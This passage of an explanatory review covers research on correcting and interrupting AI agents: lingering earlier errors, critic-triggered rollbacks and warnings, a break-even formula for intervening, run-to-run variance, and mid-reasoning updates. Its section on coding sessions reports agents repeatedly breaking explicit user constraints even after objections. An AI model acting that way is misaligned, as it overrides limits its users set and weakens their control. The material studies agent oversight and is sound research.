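|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% | 83% |
| Nemotron-32B | 78% | 62% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67% | 55% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 19% | 21% |

The two strongest models lost only a few points, and none on some other problem sets. The wrong solutions came from open-weight models, so GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were given another model's mistakes, which may affect them more or less than their own would.

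Cheng and colleagues also found that the models reused parts of the wrong solutions, even when they didn't repeat the wrong answers. They tested this with the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Each attempt can be drawn as a tree of operations, and the models' new attempts were closer in structure to the wrong solution than attempts they made without seeing it.

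This probably explains why the Qwen3 thinking models did so well on running sums. A wrong total at turn 40 doesn't help a model look up and add the word at turn 100, so a model that reasons about the new word can ignore it. But a wrong solution to the same problem looks relevant, and parts of it may be right. Debugging is closer to the second case. When the calendar agent looks for another cause of the wrong dates, it can still use part of its earlier work on the time-zone function, such as the script that reproduces the bug.

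Many models recover from a single error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly, introduced an error into one step of the written reasoning, and had the models continue from there. In 27% of cases the model corrected the error, and in another 45% it reached the right answer without mentioning the error. In the remaining 28%, the error led to a wrong answer. The models had already solved these questions, so the share of wrong answers could be higher on tasks at the limit of their ability.

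Newer models have since replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, the newest commercial models in these experiments. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had only small losses, which suggests that the effect may be even weaker in the best current models. But the largest models that Sinha and colleagues tested were still thrown off by their own earlier errors, even though length no longer hurt them, so testing a new model is safer than assuming that general progress has fixed the problem.

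### When a correction leaves the mistake in view

An added correction, such as the developer's remark at step 12, leaves the mistake in the history. Cheng and colleagues tested whether clearly labelling a mistake stops it from influencing the model, by telling models that an earlier solution was incorrect and warning them not to copy its answer. On most tasks, accuracy was still well below the level without an earlier solution, and new attempts at the Game of 24 still resembled the old one. Results were more mixed when the model itself had correctly judged the solution to be wrong. The Nemotron models then recovered most of their accuracy and sometimes exceeded the level without an earlier solution, while GPT-OSS-20B remained far below it. This comparison somewhat overstates the models' performance because it excludes every case in which they failed to spot the error.

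A user's objection may also influence a model less than the model's own earlier words. Nam and colleagues asked the three commercial models to take a side on controversial claims. The models switched to the opposite view in 28% of responses when it appeared in the history as their own earlier answer, in 18% when the user expressed it, and in under 5% when neither was the case.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) compared a single correction with a repeated one. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed a list of records and numbered each reply. Without interference, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. At about step 100, Serval raised one number in the history by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When Serval put a short reminder of the last correct number before every later message, all 20 runs returned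 to the correct count within two steps.

Another of Serval's experiments inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record, and the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs. When the model also received an exact reminder at each step, the count went wrong in none. It went wrong in 19 runs when neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder. So neither the interruption nor the added length explains the benefit, though the reminder's wording may have contributed along with the number it supplied.

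A single reminder, given just after the first error, was much less reliable. Among the 15 runs in which the count went wrong, it had these results:

- In 5 runs, the model never returned to the correct count.
- In 5 runs, it returned to the correct count and later lost it again.
- In 4 runs, it kept the correct count to the end.
- In 1 run, the error came too late to tell.

Counting is an extreme case, because the task requires the model to continue from its last number. The errors also stayed mostly within the count, and the irrelevant text had little or no measurable effect on how well the model added up the figures in each new record. An old mistake is therefore most dangerous where later steps build on it. The calendar agent's wrong diagnosis may do no harm if the agent moves on to an unrelated display bug, but if it keeps rewriting the time-zone function, each new edit starts from that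 diagnosis.

An agent's earlier steps can still influence it after a correction unless the developer also removes them from view. A remark such as "the function is correct, and the fault is in how the calendar stores dates" gives the agent another starting point, unlike a bare objection. Serval's results suggest that the developer may have to repeat the remark. But Serval's reminders came from a program that always had the right number, whereas a developer can be mistaken about the fault. An agent that follows repeated reminders closely would probably follow a wrong one too.

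## Deciding whether to intervene at all

The developer watching the calendar agent at step 12 cannot know how the run would end without intervening. Intervening helps overall only if it rescues more runs than it spoils, and that depends on how often the agent fails on its own as well as on how good the corrections are.

### The break-even failure rate

Vasudev and colleagues express this as a formula. Suppose an agent does the same N tasks once without correction and once with it. Three shares describe the result:

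- p is the share of tasks that fail without correction.
- r, the *recovery rate*, is the share of those failures that succeed with correction.
- d, the *disruption rate*, is the share of uncorrected successes that fail with correction.

Without correction, pN tasks fail, and correction rescues prN of them. The other (1 − p)N tasks succeed, and correction spoils (1 − p)dN of them. Subtracting the second number from the first and dividing by N gives

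change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The change is positive when p·r is larger than (1 − p)·d. Collecting the terms in p gives the *break-even failure rate*, above which correction helps on balance:

p > d / (r + d)

Suppose remarks like the developer's rescue 30% of failing runs and spoil 10% of sound ones. The break-even failure rate is 0.1/0.4, or 25%. If the agent fails 20 tasks in 100, the remarks rescue 6 runs and spoil 8, so they do harm on balance even though a failing run is three times as likely to be rescued as a sound run is to be spoiled. Because the failure rate p falls as agents improve, a correction that helps today's agent can hurt a better one.

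The formula gives every failure equal weight. If spoiling a run is w times as bad as rescuing one is good, the break-even rate becomes wd/(r + wd). An overseer who mainly wants to stop the calendar agent from emailing wrong times to forty people would choose a w below 1 and intervene more readily.

Vasudev and colleagues applied the calculation to a pilot of 50 household tasks from ALFWorld, with a small model, Qwen-3-8B, as the agent. They measured a failure rate of p = 0.89, a recovery rate of r = 0.12 and a disruption rate of d = 0.56. The failure rate is above the break-even rate of 0.56/0.68, or about 0.82, so intervention should help. The expected gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. The gain is positive even though intervention spoiled more than half of the runs that would have succeeded, because those were only 11% of all runs.

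### The critic experiment

The main experiment used a critic with 0.6 billion parameters. Vasudev and colleagues trained it on steps from earlier runs on HotPotQA and GAIA, and labelled each step by whether its run had succeeded. On tasks kept out of training, the critic reached an AUROC of 0.94. This means that it gives a randomly chosen step from a failing run a higher probability of failure than a randomly chosen step from a successful run 94% of the time.

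During new runs, the system intervened whenever the critic's estimated probability of failure exceeded 0.6. The rollback version undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again. The warning version left the action in place and added a message saying that the action might lead to failure and that the agent should reconsider. An agent could take up to 15 actions and receive up to three interventions. Each version ran once with the critic's raw probabilities and once with calibrated probabilities, rescaled to correct for overconfidence.

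The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over repeated runs.

| Benchmark | Model | No critic | Rollback | Rollback, calibrated | Warning | Warning, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 53.3 | 54.7 | 51.3 | 49.7 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 34.7 | 36.7 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
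| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 | 27.8 | 23.3 | 31.1 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 13.4 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 16.5 |

MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% to 38% or less on HotPotQA and lost at least 30 points on GAIA. The researchers estimate that their experiment could reliably detect changes of about 5 points on HotPotQA, 12 on GAIA and 4 on ALFWorld. MiniMax's losses are far larger than these thresholds, and Qwen's losses from warnings on HotPotQA are somewhat larger. Every other difference in the table, including the gains on ALFWorld, is too small to be sure of.

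The pilot predicted the direction of the ALFWorld result better than its size. Qwen failed 94% of the 202 tasks in the full set. With that failure rate and the pilot's r and d, the formula predicts a gain of about 8 points, but rollback gained only 1 to 2 points and warnings 2 to 3.

On GAIA, the formula predicts gains where success rates fell. Pooling HotPotQA and GAIA, Vasudev and colleagues report r = 0.25 and d = 0.15 for GLM, which gives a break-even rate of 38%. GLM failed 66% of GAIA tasks, so the formula predicts a gain of 11 points, but GLM's success rate fell by 3 to 11 points. The same calculation for Qwen predicts a gain of about 10 points, but Qwen lost 4 to 10. The formula is exact for the runs used to measure p, r and d, but r and d can change from one kind of task to another, even for the same model and critic.

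### Timing, wording and the first two steps

Further tests with Qwen on HotPotQA suggest that the critic's judgement added little. Without intervention, Qwen solved 57% of the questions. It solved 51% with calibrated rollback at the usual threshold, and 49% when equally frequent rollbacks came at random moments. Its score ranged from 43% to 54% as the threshold changed. A simple rule that allowed rollbacks only after step 5 reached 53%, about as good as the critic at its best threshold.

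The researchers also tested interventions without the accompanying text. Qwen scored slightly higher with silent warnings than with worded ones, 52.0% against 49.7%, while GLM scored slightly lower without the words. As they describe it, a silent warning lets the action proceed and adds nothing, so it should not affect the run. Yet Qwen's 52.0% is 5 points below its uncorrected score. Either the silent version changed something else, or repeated runs of the same agent can differ by about that much.

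More elaborate wording did not reliably help. When the agent's own model wrote a message suited to the situation, Qwen's score rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its score without correction, and MiniMax's score fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

All the disruptions occurred on tasks that the uncorrected agent had finished correctly within its first two steps. One question asked for a Cantonese slang term that can mean "ghost man" and also refers to Westerners. Without the critic, Qwen immediately gave the right answer, "gweilo". With the critic on, it received three interventions, searched for five steps and answered in Chinese characters, which the scoring rejected. A rule against intervening in the first two steps recovered 2 to 3 points. But if most successful HotPotQA runs end that quickly, most disruptions would occur on such tasks whatever their cause.

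Waiting to intervene has a downside on other tasks. On ALFWorld, Qwen succeeded 4.3% of the time when rollbacks were limited to later steps and 5.8% of the time with late warnings, compared with 5.8% without correction. These differences are small, but they don't suggest that a delay that protects quick answers also helps an agent that usually fails.

The same treatment also affected the models differently. Using raw probabilities, the critic intervened about 2.5 times per task with GLM and 2.8 times with MiniMax. GLM's success rate under rollback stayed at 70.3%, while MiniMax's fell by 26 points. Calibration cut interventions with GLM to 0.7 per task but barely changed the number with MiniMax. Fewer interventions therefore cannot explain why GLM's success rate did not fall without calibration.

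### What two uncorrected runs would show

The definitions of r and d treat every changed outcome as an effect of the correction. But a language-model agent's output is partly random, so the agent can fail a task once and solve it the next time without any correction.

Vasudev and colleagues give a figure that shows how much this matters. Qwen solved 57% of HotPotQA questions in one run, and perfect selection between two runs would raise that to 68%. The second run must therefore have succeeded on 11% of the questions where the first failed. If both runs have the same success rate, the reverse also happened on 11%. Someone who treated the second run as "corrected" would calculate

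r = 11/43 = 26%

d = 11/57 = 19%

although nobody had corrected anything. In 100 questions, that is 11 recoveries and 11 disruptions. In one actual set of 100 questions with the critic on, the researchers counted 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions. All 11 disruptions could be ordinary variation, including the "gweilo" run, which came from this set. Another table in the paper suggests a smaller best-of-two gain for Qwen, 5.3 points, which would halve the expected numbers. Variation of either size is far too small to explain MiniMax's loss of 26 points.

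Other agents vary as much from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) covers 60,000 coding runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Across ten repeats of an identical agent, the best and worst success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation persisted at temperature 0, which is meant to make the model always pick its most likely next word. Two runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one pair, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and failed, and the second searched a whole directory and succeeded. A critic's warning changes the text much more than this one-word difference, so even a warning with no useful content could turn some successes into failures and some failures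 into successes.

The remedy is to run each task a second time without correction, as a control. Comparing the two uncorrected runs gives a recovery rate r₀ and a disruption rate d₀ without correction. The effects of correction are then r − r₀ and d − d₀. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, using a robot controlled by a trained model. On a task with a hammer and a block, 63.5% of failed runs succeeded with correction, but 43.2% also succeeded on a plain second try. Of the successful runs, 29.1% failed with correction and 36.8% failed on a plain second try. Without the control, correction would have seemed to rescue about three times as many runs as it did, and to disrupt good runs when it actually protected them.

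Ordinary variation does not bias the overall change in success, because on average a second uncorrected run succeeds as often as the first. Subtracting it therefore does not change the 13.5-point gain that Sheng and colleagues measured on the hammer task. But applying r and d to other tasks can mislead. With the values from doing nothing, r = 26% and d = 19%, the formula predicts a gain of about 21 points on tasks that the agent fails 89% of the time, although the real gain from doing nothing is zero.

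Variation also limits what a small pilot can establish. The ALFWorld pilot's rates fit 150 pairs of runs, three for each of the 50 tasks, with 16 recoveries among 134 failures and 9 disruptions among 16 successes. If those are the counts, 25 outcomes changed, 16 of them for the better. If changes for better and worse were equally likely, at least 16 of 25 would be for the better about 11% of the time. A pilot would need about 100 changed outcomes, or about 600 pairs of runs, to reliably distinguish a split like this from chance.

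### Other explanations for the collapse

MiniMax's collapse is the strongest evidence in the experiment that intervention can do serious harm. It fits the idea that an unfamiliar event leaves an agent with a history its training did not prepare it for, but it also fits at least two other explanations.

One explanation for the lower success rate is that the agent ran out of steps. With the critic on, the share of HotPotQA runs in which MiniMax gave no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. That 43-point rise is larger than the fall in its success rate. Searches after an intervention triggered more interventions, until some agents had used up their 15 actions. With a higher limit, some of these agents might have returned to their first answer. An experimenter could test this by not counting undone actions towards the limit.

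The other explanation is that the agents responded sensibly to a false alarm. A person who gives a correct answer and is told that it will probably fail may reasonably look for another. An agent that trusted such warnings completely would do worse whenever they were wrong, however familiar they were. In the set of 100 questions with 11 disruptions, 78 runs received at least three interventions, although Qwen failed only 42 of the questions without intervention. At least 36 questions that it could answer by itself therefore received the maximum number of interventions. An experimenter could separate the effects of false alarms and unfamiliarity by giving equally wrong warnings in common and in unusual wording.

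In coding, the content of a critique clearly matters. *RIPPLE* (2026), which presents a training method for coding agents, changes only the critique that the agent reads and holds the history, the code, the remaining steps and the random seed fixed. Compared with no critique, a specific diagnosis raised recovery within eight turns by 23.1 points, a generic critique of similar length and style raised it by 2.2, and one that pointed in the wrong direction lowered it by 14.2. But RIPPLE trains agents to use critiques, so critiques would be more familiar to its agent than the critic's rollbacks probably were to MiniMax.

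Specific warnings may also interfere less with correct work. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested warnings about the details of an agent's tool calls, on tasks similar to those used to train the critic. Generic warnings raised success from 16.4% to 20.3% and wrongly blocked 9.4% of calls. Specific warnings raised success to 22.1% and wrongly blocked 2.9%. On less familiar tasks, the rates of wrongful blocking were much closer, at 15.9% for generic warnings and 13.2% for specific ones.

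### Why an accurate critic can choose the wrong runs

An AUROC of 0.94 does not establish that the critic can pick out runs that are going wrong, because a critic can score well just by recognising hard tasks. If it gave every run of a task the same score, based only on difficulty, it could still separate most failures from most successes across a mixed set of tasks. Among runs of the same task, though, its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as guessing. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore examines how much of a monitor's measured accuracy remains in comparisons between successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model.

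Vasudev and colleagues' critic shows signs of the same weakness. In an extra test, they took questions on which one uncorrected run had succeeded and another had failed, and picked the run that the critic rated less likely to fail. This method picked the successful run for 7 of 11 questions with GLM and 2 of 8 with Qwen. The total, 9 of 19, is about what chance would give, but the sample is too small to rule out some skill.

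Whether to intervene depends on which kind of failure a critic detects. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) argues that a hard issue calls for stopping or human help, a weak model for a stronger one, and only a bad run for another try. In its data on coding agents, bad runs were common enough to make retrying worthwhile, but current predictors could hardly identify them. If a critic mainly recognises hard tasks, it will often interrupt agents that cannot do the task anyway.

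Visible mistakes are also a poor reason to intervene. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that 71% of successful coding runs contained at least one error. But 92% of successful runs responded to at least one error signal before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of failed runs. An overseer might therefore do better to watch for an agent ignoring a failed test than for any failed test.

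The right alarm threshold can also differ between tasks. In *RESCUE* (2026), developers tuned a robot monitor to raise false alarms in 5% of successful runs, but it raised them in 26.5% of new successful runs. The monitor still ranked runs well, so AUROC alone would not have revealed the problem.

Even when a run is certain to fail, a given correction may not save it. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained separate models to estimate the chance of success with and without a "refresh", a correction that makes the agent look at its surroundings again. Their system intervened only when the estimates showed a benefit, with extra weight given to possible harm. On new ALFWorld tasks, this raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%, rescuing 11 runs and spoiling 2. A method that checked only for faulty observations, and intervened about as often,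 rescued 6 and spoiled none. The difference between the two methods is within the margin of error.

### Later experiments on intervention

Xiao and colleagues also made a more controlled comparison than two separate runs allow. They saved a run at one point and continued it from there with and without a refresh, using settings that removed random variation. When the agent had received an outdated observation, refreshing rescued 17 of 106 tasks and spoiled 10. When the observation had been correct, refreshing rescued 2 and spoiled 6. Refreshing could therefore spoil a run even though it gave the agent only true information.

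The rescues did not depend much on the information either. In a smaller set of tasks, the full refresh rescued ten runs, and a version that looked but hid the result from the agent rescued eight of those ten. The extra action alone was apparently enough to change the course of most of them. This resembles the variation between uncorrected runs, where almost any change may help an agent that is heading for failure and hurt one that is heading for success.

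In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) found clearer benefits from their system, which diagnoses a failure and gives the agent a few lessons from similar cases. They saved 200 runs just before an intervention and continued each one with and without it. The corrected continuation scored higher in 74 pairs and lower in 25, with 101 ties. Random variation should favour both sides equally, so an advantage this large points to a real effect. The result also fits the break-even formula, because the agent used a small model that failed most of its tasks, and the system intervened only after diagnosing a problem.

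That diagnosis was essential. On WebShop, the agent's average reward was 0.170 alone and 0.468 with Sentry. When Ji and colleagues gave guidance at every scheduled check, whether or not the agent needed it, the reward fell to 0.136. They also tested four other monitoring systems on four benchmarks with the same small model, and in 5 of the 16 combinations the agent did worse than without a monitor. Wink, by Nanda and colleagues, raised the WebShop reward to 0.264 but lowered progress on recorded web tasks from 42% to 37%.

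A stronger agent has more successful runs that an intervention could spoil. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites Vasudev and colleagues and reports a similar pattern in coding, where feedback from a second model improved a weak agent but lowered a strong agent's success rate. Its system limits the share of successful runs it may interrupt, and sets its threshold to catch as many failing runs as possible within that limit. It restarts a flagged run instead of correcting it, and a restart with nothing carried over added only 0.2 points. *AEGIS* (2026), a robot project, also cites the 26-point loss as its reason for adding control conditions and a safeguard against harm from early intervention.

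Agents also often repair an error before help could arrive. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that used computers and websites. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps, though some recoveries took up to 78. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 66% of its errors on desktop tasks, compared with 46% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced both and, if the trend has continued, need help with fewer errors.

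Duan and colleagues then tried to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would recover. Their method found between 59% and 75% of the errors that stayed unresolved, depending on the model, so an overseer who used it would still miss at least a quarter of the cases that needed help. They did not test any interventions, so their results don't show whether help would work. Even when agents recovered from all their visible errors, they completed only 60% of the tasks.

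### Choosing the better of two runs

If the task does no harm until someone accepts the result, the overseer can run the agent twice without intervening and keep the better result. The following table compares this method with rollbacks on HotPotQA under ideal conditions. In the third column, rollbacks occur only in runs that would otherwise fail. In the last column, a perfect judge picks the better of two finished runs.

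| Model | One uncorrected run | Rollback with perfect failure prediction | Best of two with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

The text of the paper by Vasudev and colleagues reports gains of 11 to 17 points from choosing the better of two runs, but its tables support 6.7 to 11. With a perfect judge, a second run helps only when the first one fails, so rollback and a fresh run both amount to a second chance for failing runs. Rollback rescued 18% of Qwen's failures, 16% of GLM's and 11% of MiniMax's, while a fresh run rescued 26%, 23% and 31%. By these figures, all three models did better starting over than retrying from partway through a troubled run. Elsewhere, the paper gives smaller best-of-two gains of 5.3 points for Qwen and 5.6 for GLM. Using those gains, rollback would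 do better than a fresh run for Qwen, and a fresh run would do only slightly better for GLM.

Real judges perform much worse than perfect ones. Choosing by the critic's score raised GLM's results by 1.5 points but lowered Qwen's by 2.6. In coding, *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) found that a trained judge improved results as the number of runs grew but stayed well short of perfect selection. A developer with a reliable test for the calendar bug has a nearly perfect judge for that bug, but one who can only compare two plausible explanations may gain little from the second run.

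### Running a pilot

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before switching on automatic intervention. With an uncorrected control added, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose tasks like those the agent will really do, with outcomes that someone can check. Keep some aside for a second test.
2. Settle every detail of the correction in advance: the critic, its threshold, the wording, the earliest step at which it may act and the maximum number of interventions.
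3. Run each task twice without correction and once with it, under the same step limit. Do all three in the same period. Sheng and colleagues saw the success rate of unchanged code vary by 14.5 points between separate launches.
4. Use the first uncorrected run and the corrected run to calculate p, r, d and the break-even rate d/(r + d). Use the two uncorrected runs to calculate r₀ and d₀.
5. Count the recoveries and the disruptions. If the totals are close, or fewer than a few dozen outcomes changed, add tasks before drawing a conclusion.
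6. Read the spoiled runs. Check whether the agent abandoned a correct answer, ran out of steps or stopped to ask the user, which Nanda and colleagues saw after some of Wink's interventions. If the correction needs changing, test the new version on the tasks kept aside.
7. Let the judge that will be available in practice choose between the two uncorrected runs, and compare the result with the corrected runs. Vasudev and colleagues prefer this method whenever d is larger than r, since correction can then help only an agent that fails more than half of its tasks.
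8. Switch the correction on only if p exceeds the break-even rate by a clear margin. Repeat the pilot when the model, the critic or the kind of task changes.

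## Giving new instructions to a running agent

A critic warns an agent only that its run may fail. A person who interrupts usually adds something more specific, such as a missing fact, a changed goal or a request to finish sooner. Suppose the developer tells the calendar agent at step 12 that the program stores its dates in London time. The agent can use this fact, but it also has to work out which of its earlier steps the fact undermines.

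### Why developers interrupt and what follows

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by their apparent reason. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in only 5% did users want to change the requirements. Developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) gave similar reasons. Of these developers, 57% watch the agent's output and step in when needed. They most often step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or taken a wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they asked for (51%).

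*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for episodes in which a developer visibly objected to the agent's work, and kept 16,118 episodes. The conversation shows a solution in only 9.3% of them. The outcome of the rest is unknown, partly because developers report failures more readily than they confirm successes. Of the solved episodes, 91.5% ended with the agent fixing the problem after the developer objected, 5.5% with the developer taking over, and 3% with the agent fixing it unprompted. Because an episode counted only if a developer objected, most mistakes that agents repaired by themselves never entered the data. The 3% figure is therefore not evidence that agents rarely notice their own mistakes.

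The most common complaint, in 38% of episodes, was that the agent had broken an explicit constraint. Some agents did so again after repeated objections. Tang and colleagues found that such complaints made up a growing share of all complaints over time, even though complaints per user message fell.

Who interrupts also matters. In its study of expertise in agentic coding, Anthropic separately analyzed sessions that had run into trouble, such as a failed test. People with expert knowledge of the task reached verified success in 15% of these sessions, compared with 4% for novices. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The comparison adjusted for the kind of work and its estimated value. An expert's corrections may contain better information, but experts may also describe the task better from the start.

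None of these records shows how the same session would have gone without the interruption. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 lowest-rated sessions in their data and often found that a user had interrupted and ended the session before the agent produced anything useful. The agent may have been about to succeed, or it may have been going to fail anyway. Finding out requires an experiment that interrupts agents on purpose.

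### Cutting into a model's reasoning

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) did this with thinking models in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*. They first let a model finish its reasoning on a problem to measure its length. They then cut the same reasoning at a point between 10% and 90% of that length, inserted a message and let the model continue. The problems ranged from school arithmetic to AIME competition mathematics and programming contests. The three main models were Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2, all small and open-weight, because the companies that sell larger models do not let outsiders edit a model's reasoning. The models had no tools and changed nothing outside their own text, so the experiment isolates how new text in the history affects what the model writes next.

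Some messages ordered the model to stop reasoning and answer at once. Answers were generally more accurate the later this order came. But on hard problems, early orders often made answers several times longer than usual, and sometimes ten times longer, because the model kept reasoning inside its answer. Wu and colleagues call this *reasoning leakage*. In one case, a model had to write a program that finds which roads in a network are essential to the shortest route. After the order to stop reasoning, it filled the program with dozens of comments in which it proposed a rule, found a counterexample and tried again.

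Leakage can also make the answer unclear. When told to stop and answer a word problem about a woman's age, the small model Qwen3-1.7B put 12 in the answer box as instructed. It then explained its working, reached the correct answer, 24, and put that in a second box. A program that read only the first box would have recorded the wrong answer, and a user who needed a quick reply would have waited longer than expected after telling the model to stop.

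In other messages, Wu and colleagues asked the model to hurry but allowed it to go on thinking. This reduced accuracy only slightly on easier problems. On harder ones accuracy fell by up to 30%, mostly because the model ended its reasoning almost immediately, which they call *panic*. They counted a run as panic if the model used less than 1% of its remaining text allowance before it stopped thinking. GPT-OSS-20B panicked in 30% of its AIME runs when the request came 30% of the way through, and in 5% when it came at 90%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often than the 20B version, 53% against 31% in the direct comparison.

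One AIME problem shows that a model may get an answer wrong after losing only the time to check its work. Jen picks four numbers from ten, and a lottery then draws four. She wins a prize if at least two of hers match and the grand prize if all four do. The task is to find the probability that she won the grand prize, given that she won something. Of the 210 possible draws, 115 win a prize and one wins the grand prize, so the probability is 1/115, and the required answer is the sum of the numerator and denominator, 116. GPT-OSS had already found the 115 and was checking it when the request to hurry arrived. It stopped checking, wrote out the solution correctly until the final division, and then gave 1/105 and an answer of 106. Hurrying took away its chance to catch the slip, though a model can also make such a slip without being hurried.

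The wording of the request may have encouraged panic. Wu and colleagues wrote it into the model's own reasoning as a promise to "deliver the solution without delay". A model that continues this text consistently will stop soon, so some of the panic may be the model obeying an instruction that left no room for a final check. A developer in a hurry could instead tell the calendar agent what to leave out, for example by asking it to finish its current test and skip the optional clean-up.

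### When the facts change

The remaining messages changed the problem. Wu and colleagues altered several facts in each mathematics problem before the model saw it, then supplied the original facts partway through. A model might start work on a triangle with two sides of 10 units and later be told that they are 8. Wu and colleagues confirmed that models almost always got the original problem wrong if they never received the update, so a model had to use the new facts to succeed.

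Accuracy fell by up to 60% compared with models that had the right facts from the start, and it fell most when the update came late. A model that learns of a change near the end has more reasoning to revise. The pattern was the same when Qwen3-8B received updates at the end of a paragraph instead of mid-sentence, so waiting for a natural break did not help.

In many of the failures, the model acknowledged the update but did not treat it as reliable. In one programming problem, a jury scored each band in a music contest from 0 to y, and the update changed the range to 1 to y. The model restated the correction, cited the conflicting range in the problem statement, and went back and forth between the two. Wu and colleagues call this *self-doubt* and attribute about 80% of the errors after updates to it, although GPT-OSS showed very little of it. Another language model, GPT-5, classified the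 errors, and its labels matched those of human readers on 88% of a sample of 50.

A model has some reason to distrust the update, because it appeared between two markers in the middle of the model's own reasoning, where users do not normally write. General instructions at the start described such updates, but that may not outweigh training in which text like this rarely or never appeared.

### A sentence that accepts the update

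To remedy this, the researchers surrounded the update with a few words in the model's own voice: a notice that the user had sent an update, the statement "I have verified that the update is provided by the user", and a statement that the reasoning would now take the update into account.

This brought accuracy back to normal on the two easier sets of mathematics problems but recovered only part of the lost accuracy on AIME. In programming, Qwen3 still often failed after an update, while GPT-OSS did equally well whenever the update came and never needed more than 110% of its usual reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Llama3-8B, a weaker model, remained less accurate than when uninterrupted, even with the added words. A paraphrase of those words worked about as well as the original.

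This comparison nearly tests whether unfamiliarity itself causes errors, because the new fact is the same with and without the introduction. The model made many more errors without the introduction. But the introduction also included a statement that the update was genuine and an instruction to use it, so clearer instructions alone could explain the improvement.

Another comparison gives some evidence that where the update appears matters. Wu and colleagues closed the model's reasoning and sent the update as an ordinary user message, with no added sentence. Models did better this way than with the bare update inside their reasoning, but slightly worse than when a sentence introduced the update there. Magistral showed the largest difference between the user message and the introduced update. Some of that difference may come from formatting, since Qwen3 and Magistral often failed to reopen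 their reasoning correctly after a user message. Their scores stayed fairly low even when the researchers ignored formatting errors.

For most developers the user message is the only option, since only someone who runs the model can write into its reasoning. The model had verified nothing, so the sentence introducing the update might make it accept a false update just as readily. The experiment could not reveal this danger because every update in it was true and useful.

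It is uncertain how far these results apply to the best current models. As a rough check, Wu and colleagues switched off the hidden reasoning of GPT-5.4-Mini and had it reason in its visible answer instead. Leakage, panic and self-doubt all appeared, but the model is much weaker in this mode than in normal use.

### Updates during web tasks

An agent that has already clicked, typed and submitted has to revise more than its reasoning. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, built InterruptBench from 165 tasks on copies of real kinds of website, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. Each task came in three versions:

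- In an *addition*, the first request omits a detail and the user supplies it later.
- In a *revision*, the first request contains a mistake and the user corrects it.
- In a *retraction*, the first request contains an extra condition and the user withdraws it.

They first let an agent work on the faulty request to the end. They then replayed the first 60% of that run, inserted the user's message and let the agent continue. The first request and the message together always made up the original task. The table shows the results for additions, with each run judged against the complete request.

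| Model | Success became failure | Failure became success | Solved without the update | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 70 | 13% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 55 | 13% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 52 | 8% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5 | 35 | 12% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 2 | 32 | 8% | 27% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 27 | 8% | 22% |

Updates clearly helped on balance, and most of the gain came within about ten actions of the message. Successful agents needed few extra steps, which suggests they kept the useful part of their earlier work. Most models wrote more text after an update, especially in runs that failed with or without it. Haiku wrote about 2,600 extra tokens in those runs.

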